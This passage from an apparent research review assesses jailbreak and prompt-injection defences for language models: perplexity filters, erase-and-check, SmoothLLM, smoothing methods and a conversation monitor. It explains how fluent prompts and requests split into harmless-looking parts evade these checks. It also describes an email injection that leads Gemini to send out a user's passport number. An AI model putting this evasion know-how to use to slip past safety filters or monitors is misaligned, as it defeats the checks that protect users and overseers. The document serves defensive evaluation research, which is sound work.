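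Applying one limit to all five attacks also changes how they compare. PAIR, AutoDAN and BEAST produce fairly fluent text by design, which had seemed a practical advantage over attacks that produce gibberish. When PRS and GCG had to pass the same fluency test, PRS still did far better than the other three. GCG had a much weaker lead, averaging 0.24 to AutoDAN's 0.19, and AutoDAN did better on several models, including Gemma 2 2B (0.50 to 0.30). PRS may owe some of its strength to its template, which the limit allows as long as it is fluent.

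The success rates depend on HarmBench's automatic judge. When two of the researchers labelled 2,000 responses by hand, they found that the judge had counted 4% of the failures as successes and missed 18% of the successes. These errors affect the absolute rates more than the comparison between attacks with and without the limit, because the same judge scored both. The models tested had at most 13 billion parameters and dated from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't show how current large models would fare. The limit made attacks on these models comparable and somewhat less successful, but it did not make most of the models safe.

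### Fluent text can be harmful

A perplexity filter measures how predictable a text is, not what it requests, so it can't catch a harmful request in plain English. The spammer's intended message, "Claim your prize", had a low perplexity of 6. The filter used by Boreiko and colleagues rejected one of the 300 unaltered HarmBench requests.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect at Google DeepMind in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. In their tests, an attacker hid instructions in an email to make Gemini, Google's assistant, send out the user's passport number. A perplexity filter checked the email, with its threshold set to reject 1% of emails without hidden instructions.

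On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the filter detected 68.75% of the emails from an attack that produces unreadable text. It detected none from two attacks that produce readable text, although these had succeeded up to 98.2% and 87.8% of the time without a defence. None of the attacks had adapted to the filter, so the 68.75% detection rate would probably be lower against an attacker who knew about it. Similarly, in the audit *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records at any of five thresholds.

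Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of what looks odd to people. Chen and colleagues' crude attack made larger changes and more grammar errors than the published attacks, yet its texts had lower perplexity. They suspect that language models are trained on so much informal online writing that misspellings no longer raise perplexity much. A perplexity limit meant to represent a suspicious human reader may therefore allow text that the reader would notice at once and exclude text that the reader would accept.

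### Ordinary text that fails the test

A filter built mainly on English treats text in unfamiliar languages as strange. Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests into twelve languages and recorded how many the filter rejected.

| Language | Rejected | Language | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7% | German | 29.0% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% | Spanish | 26.3% |
| Polish | 52.3% | Turkish | 17.3% |
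| Czech | 51.7% | Russian | 1.0% |
| French | 37.7% | Japanese | 0.3% |
| Korean | 0.0% | Chinese | 0.0% |

The requests were harmful, but the filter doesn't measure harm, so it should reject harmless requests in a similar style about as often. The researchers conclude that the filter generalises well to other languages on average. That conclusion is too favourable, because the filter would reject more than a third of short requests in French and two thirds in Finnish.

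The zeros for Korean and Chinese may also point to a problem with the filter. It uses Llama 2's tokeniser, which works best for English and may split a single Korean or Chinese character into fragments that nearly always occur together. Almost any text in those languages would then look predictable, so the filter would barely test it.

Prompts in an English dialect that is rare in the corpus should run the same risk as French prompts, for the same reason. The low rejection rate for English doesn't rule this out, because it was measured on requests in standard English. Measuring the rate for dialect speakers would require a separate test on prompts they wrote themselves.

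Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and may cause many false alarms. Their 1% false-alarm rate is for emails and doesn't cover these kinds of text. Boreiko and colleagues reduce the problem by including code in their corpus, but this also lets the attacker use the pairs that the code makes familiar to the filter. For most of the models they examined, successful PRS and GCG attacks used pairs typical of code.

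False alarms may also be more common for long prompts, because any window can cause a rejection. A 30-token instruction contains 23 windows, and a 1,000-token document contains 993. If the risk grew in proportion to the number of windows, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for the instruction would become about 4% for the document. The true figure could be higher or lower, since unusual passages tend to cluster.

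A provider can catch more attacks by lowering the threshold, but the filter will then raise more false alarms. When Boreiko and colleagues set it to pass 95% of ordinary text windows instead of 99.9%, PRS could hardly succeed more than 25% of the time on Llama 2 7B, down from about 62%. The stricter filter would also reject fifty times as many ordinary windows, and it could reject well over 5% of whole ordinary prompts.

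A stricter threshold may also help less on other models. The researchers sent attacks developed under various thresholds to six larger models, including GPT-4o, and found that the attacks' success rates stayed high on most of them however strict the threshold had been. They suggest that perplexity filters could make providers' models much safer with little effect on users. Their result seems to weaken this suggestion, because prompts fluent enough to pass a strict filter often worked on the larger models too.

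## What happens when the assumed limits are wrong

If a study's feasible set is too small, a filter may appear safe only because the study left out edits that real attackers can make. If the set is too large, the study counts inputs that no attacker could use, which may make a useful filter look ineffective.

Studies of the repaired spam filter, which counts only "prize" and "claim", can make either error. A study that allows only additions will certify the filter on "claim prize", but a real spammer can write "claim award" instead. A study that allows deletions, and counts any cleared message as a success, will conclude that the filter fails because it clears "claim" on its own, even though no spammer would bother to send that message.

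If the set of allowed edits is too small, a successful attack is still valid because a real attacker could submit the same input. However, a certificate or a low success rate may mislead, since a real attacker could also make edits outside the set. If the set is too large, a certificate still holds because the set covers every edit a real attacker could make, but a successful attack may have used an edit that a real attacker could not. Some sets, such as the synonym lists that Jia and colleagues used, probably leave out some edits that a real attacker could make and include others that they could not.

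### An audit of six defences

*Breaking the Assumptions*, the August 2026 preprint that found no perplexity detections in 3,000 records, looks for defences that assume too small a set of edits. For it, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy chose six defences that people can add to a model running on their own computer. Three are erase-and-check, SmoothLLM and a perplexity filter. The other three are semantic smoothing, self-denoised smoothing and a sequential monitor. Semantic smoothing rewrites the prompt several times, for example by paraphrasing it, and takes a vote on the responses. Self-denoised smoothing hides some of the words, asks the model to fill the gaps, and also takes a vote. The sequential monitor examines a conversation after every message and can stop it.

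The researchers collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including some they wrote themselves, and tested them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The tests produced 13,800 records, each covering one prompt or conversation under one setting. They call the prompts semantic, meaning that the text is about as fluent as ordinary writing and that removing a short part would not stop the attack.

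For each defence, the researchers wrote down the condition it depends on and asked whether a semantic prompt could meet it. They then predicted the results if the condition failed, and compared the prediction with the data. Erase-and-check, for instance, recovers a harmful request to which someone has added text. If the harm runs through the whole prompt, erasing more of it should make no difference, so they predicted the same success rate at every erase length. They say they fixed all the predictions before looking at the results.

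The table gives attack success rates for single messages.

| Defence | Condition tested | Mean of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 13.33% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | Changing some characters breaks the attack | 15.17% | 38% | 49% |
| Erase-and-check | Erasing the end exposes a harmful request | 13.16% | 20% | 43% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Filling in hidden words removes the attack | 10.66% | 36% | 28% |
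| Semantic smoothing | Rewriting removes the attack | 16.00% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Perplexity filter | Attacks have unusually high perplexity | 11.53% | 11% | 52% |

Without a defence, the other four models refused all 100 prompts, so the averages depend mostly on Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. No defence changed the average by more than 2.67 points. Erasing up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt gave exactly the same average, as predicted, even though 50% of a typical prompt was 198 tokens.

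The researchers tested the monitor on 6,000 conversations of four messages each, in which the attacker divided a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. The attack succeeded in 2,526 of them, and the monitor raised no alarm in 87.9% of these. Its stopping rule keeps a running total

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ), starting from G₀ = 0,

where ℓᵢ is the evidence from message i. This is positive if the message looks more like part of an attack than part of a harmless conversation, and negative if the reverse is true. The monitor stops the conversation when G reaches a threshold h. If h = 5, three messages with evidence of 2 each raise the total to 2, 4 and 6, so the monitor stops at the third. But the pupil who asks for 15 + 15 + 15 + 15 and then 60 + 60 + 60 might provide evidence of −1 each time, which leaves the total at 0. Mathematicians have proved that this rule detects a change about as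 quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms. The proof requires the evidence to be positive on average once the attack has begun, and dividing the request removes that evidence.

### Reading the audit's numbers

The 3,000 perplexity records come from 100 prompts, each counted for six models and five thresholds. A prompt that passes the strictest threshold also passes the other four, so the evidence is much closer to 100 independent tests than to 3,000. Zero detections in 100 tests would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%. The lack of detections also follows almost directly from the definition of a semantic prompt, which requires ordinary perplexity. The more informative finding is that people share such prompts publicly and that some work on two of the six models.

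Several changes in the table can't be effects of the defences. Perplexity filters and erase-and-check, as Kumar and colleagues define it, can only block a prompt. They don't change the prompts they let through, so they can't make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Yet the success rate rose from 0% to 11% against DeepSeek-R1 under erase-and-check, and from 0% to 5% against Gemma 4 under the perplexity filter. The runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps through randomness in the responses, errors by the automatic judge or details of the set-up.

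This casts doubt on the audit's claim that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe. The attack success rate rose by 14 points, only slightly more than the 11 points for DeepSeek-R1. The rise is statistically significant at p ≈ 0.03, but one such result could easily occur by chance among 30 comparisons. Robey and colleagues had also warned that when SmoothLLM garbles a prompt too heavily, the model may reply that the question makes no sense, and some judges count that reply as a jailbreak. Self-denoised smoothing had a larger effect, lowering the success rate against Granite 4.1 by 28 points (p < 0.001), although Pratap and colleagues call the Phi-4 rise the largest effect in their single-message tests.

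The 87.9% figure applies to the researchers' own version of the monitor. The published framework judges the whole conversation so far but doesn't specify how to turn the evidence into a decision, so they added the running total. Half of their records also use a scorer that only looks for keywords. They note that the original monitor had a reported success rate of 93% on another benchmark. They did not run the same conversations without a monitor, so their results don't show how many attacks it prevented.

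Their version also raised an alarm in 15.1% of the conversations that did not end in a jailbreak, compared with 12.1% of those that did. They treat the 15.1% as false alarms. But if all 6,000 conversations were attacks, as the reported success rates imply, many of those alarms may have correctly flagged attacks that failed.

The attackers did not know which defence they faced and did not adapt their prompts to it. An attacker who adapted could do at least as well, so the failures are more convincing and the improvement on Granite 4.1, which a better attack might remove, is less so.

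### When a certificate is silent

The certificate for erase-and-check applies only to prompts that consist of a flagged request plus a few added tokens. A semantic prompt may not have this form, in which case the certificate guarantees nothing about it, and a successful attack with that prompt would not refute the certificate. Refuting it would take a prompt that the filter flags and a permitted addition after which the procedure clears the result, which would reveal a mistake in the proof or the program. Kumar and colleagues claim only this conditional guarantee, and suggest certificates that allow changes to the harmful request itself as future work.

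A defence may still work against attacks that its certificate does not cover. SmoothLLM's guarantee covers only suffixes that are fragile, an assumption that Robey and colleagues describe as a simplification. They also tested SmoothLLM on PAIR, an attack that rewords the whole request, and found that it halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Across four models, a perplexity filter reduced PAIR's success by 32%, while SmoothLLM reduced it by 60%. The audit lists PAIR among the attacks that leave recognisable traces in the text, whereas Robey and colleagues call it semantic. If PAIR is semantic, these results are evidence that both defences can sometimes stop semantic attacks.

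The audit describes most of the original papers accurately, but its account of erase-and-check is confusing. It groups the procedure with methods that take a majority vote among random copies, although the original flags a prompt if *any* version looks harmful. It also gives the DistilBERT filter's certified accuracy as 99%, while the original paper reports 100%. More seriously, it describes 283 records in which every version of the prompt was "unsafe", and counts 91 of them as jailbreaks the defence missed. Under the original rule, one unsafe version is enough to flag a prompt, so all 283 should be detections. Either "unsafe" refers to something other than the filter's verdict, or the researchers tested a different procedure. The 13.16% success rate may therefore not apply to erase-and-check as published.

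The audit is correct that no certificate against jailbreaks exists for self-denoised or semantic smoothing. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) gives a certificate for classification tasks. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) relies on measured success rates for jailbreaks, including tests in which the attack targets the defended model directly. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) also relies on experiments, covering three models and three attacks. Other researchers had already recognised that perplexity filters have a limited scope. Shi and colleagues, for example, expected them to work only on attacks whose text people can't interpret.

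### Training on attacks that could not happen

Developers sometimes deliberately choose too large a set of allowed edits, because realistic attacks are slow to generate and training a classifier on unrealistic ones would be faster. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach on text, network traffic and malware. Generating a realistic example took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long as generating the fastest unrealistic one. For malware, the times were 45 seconds and 0.002 seconds.

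Training a classifier on examples from a large set doesn't guarantee protection on a smaller set inside it, because the training includes only the examples that a particular attack finds. The table shows accuracy against a realistic attack after three kinds of training.

| Task | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
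| Offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.2% | 43.21% |
| News topics | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Traffic from the Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Traffic from the Rbot botnet | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Traffic from the Virut botnet | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.25% | 75.35% to 76.83% | 95.24% |

None of the unrealistic traffic examples obeyed the rules that real traffic must follow, yet training a detector of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) on them gave complete protection against the realistic attack. It also harmed normal performance less than training on realistic attacks did. On Virut, the chance of ranking a random botnet example above a random harmless one fell from 80.0% to 78.8%, compared with 71.9% after training on realistic attacks. For text, the protection was only partial, and generating four times as many unrealistic examples didn't improve it.

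Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing how the attacks move an example inside the classifier. They measured each change's direction, and its length relative to the distance to the nearest ordinary example of the class the attacker wants to imitate. For malware, the realistic and unrealistic attacks had an average cosine similarity of only 0.39, and the realistic changes were far longer. For text and traffic, the similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97.

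This explains why unrealistic training failed for malware, but not why it worked better for traffic than for text. The two text attacks matched each other in direction about as well as the attacks on Neris and Virut traffic did, and they matched better in length. The researchers also note that the realistic text examples were more varied than the unrealistic ones, while both traffic attacks mostly changed the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port. This may explain why the training worked better for traffic. But the researchers found these patterns after seeing the results, and in only three domains, so developers can't yet rely on them to predict when unrealistic training will work.

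The labels "realistic" and "unrealistic" are also debatable for text. The study treats TextFooler's word replacements as realistic and an attack that changes characters as unrealistic. But in its example, TextFooler turns "poorly executed comedy" into "faintly executed comedy", which changes the meaning. The readers in the study by Morris and colleagues had also rated TextFooler poorly for preserving meaning. The character attack produces "pKorly executed comedy", which any reader can still understand. A spelling checker removed 87.4% of the successful character attacks and 7.31% of TextFooler's, so misspellings are unrealistic if the provider corrects spelling first, but a spammer has good reason to use them if it doesn't.

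### Searching the set properly

A study that assumes the right limits on edits will still overestimate a filter if its attacker searches poorly for edits that evade it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

Robey and colleagues call attacks adapted to a particular defence the gold standard for evaluation, and they tried one on SmoothLLM. The original attack uses calculus to choose its changes, which is impossible when the defence alters characters at random. They therefore built an approximate version of SmoothLLM on which the calculus works, and optimised suffixes against that. The new suffixes were no more successful against SmoothLLM than suffixes designed for an undefended model. This is some evidence that SmoothLLM is robust, but the approximation may have differed too much from the real defence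 to produce effective suffixes.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested suffixes optimised both to jailbreak the model and to have low perplexity. At the highest weight on perplexity that kept the attack effective, the suffixes almost always passed a filter that scored the whole prompt, but only 20% passed one that scored it in windows. Boreiko and colleagues later adapted attacks to their own windowed filter, and the strongest usually succeeded. The models and filters differed, but the 20% rate was evidently not the limit of what attacks using fluent text could achieve.

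The faster variants of erase-and-check raise the same concern. In one, Kumar and colleagues repeatedly erase the token whose removal makes the remaining text look most harmful. After nine rounds, this variant detected over 94% of prompts with attack suffixes of up to 20 tokens. But the researchers had not adapted the suffixes to the erasing, and the same was true for the variant that checks a random sample.

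### A specification for a study of a school's filter

Suppose a school wants to test the input filter meant to stop its assistant from doing multiplication for pupils. The researchers might specify the study as follows.

| Item | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Starting inputs | 200 requests such as "Can you work out 12 times 15?", all of which the filter flags as written | Requests that the filter misses without any edits need a separate count |
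| Editable fields | The pupil's message only, in a new conversation | The school controls its instructions, the template and the start of the reply |
| Operations | Any additions, deletions, replacements or reordering, up to 200 tokens | The pupil can type anything, and the website enforces the length limit |
| Preservation test | Two readers who see only the new message both write down the original multiplication, and the message does not contain the answer | The intent must survive, but the wording need not |
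| Fluency test | None in the main test; in a second test, the message must also pass a perplexity filter | Nobody reads the pupils' messages, but the school is considering such a filter |
| Budgets | 50 messages to the filter for each starting request; the attacker knows how the filter works but sees only its verdicts | The school can limit attempts but can't keep the design secret |
| Success criterion | The attacker submits one message that the filter has cleared, and it passes the preservation test | The study is about the filter, so it counts correct replies separately |

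Write M(u) for the multiplication that the readers assign to message u. The feasible set in the main test is

F(x) = {u : |u| ≤ 200, M(u) = M(x), and u does not contain the answer}.

This set includes "How many eggs are in 15 boxes of 12?" but not the request for the 12 times table. If the school forbids times tables too, the researchers should add requests for them to the starting inputs. The set also excludes "Is 12 times 15 equal to 180?", because a pupil who asks that already has the answer.

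The second test needs both the preservation test and the perplexity filter. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2, an early language model, gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237, and "This film is goodd" 1,045. A fluency test with a perplexity threshold of 500 would therefore accept the reversed opinion and reject the typo.

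The attacker has to choose one cleared message because readers make mistakes. If readers wrongly accepted 1% of unsuitable messages, and their errors were independent, checking 50 messages for each request would give a 39% chance of a false success, compared with 1% for checking one message.

Suppose the attacker succeeds on 60 of the 200 requests in the main test, and the assistant answers 51 of those correctly. The filter's failure rate under this feasible set is then at least 30%, and pupils using this attack would get the right answer 25.5% of the time. In the second test, the attacker might succeed on 44 requests, or 22%. If the measured rate rose instead, that would be hardness inversion, and the researchers would know that their search in the main test had missed some successful edits.

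If the attack failed on all 200 requests, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that it would succeed on fewer than about 1.5% of similar requests, but messages that evade the filter could still exist.

Small changes to the specification would bring back both errors. Without the preservation test, "Hello" would count as a successful attack on every request. If the attacker could only add words after the original request, the study would miss the egg question. The set also excludes a pupil who splits a multiplication into several additions, and testing that would require whole conversations as starting inputs. The researchers should also send the filter 200 permitted requests, such as adding up bus fares, because otherwise a filter that flags every message would get a perfect score.
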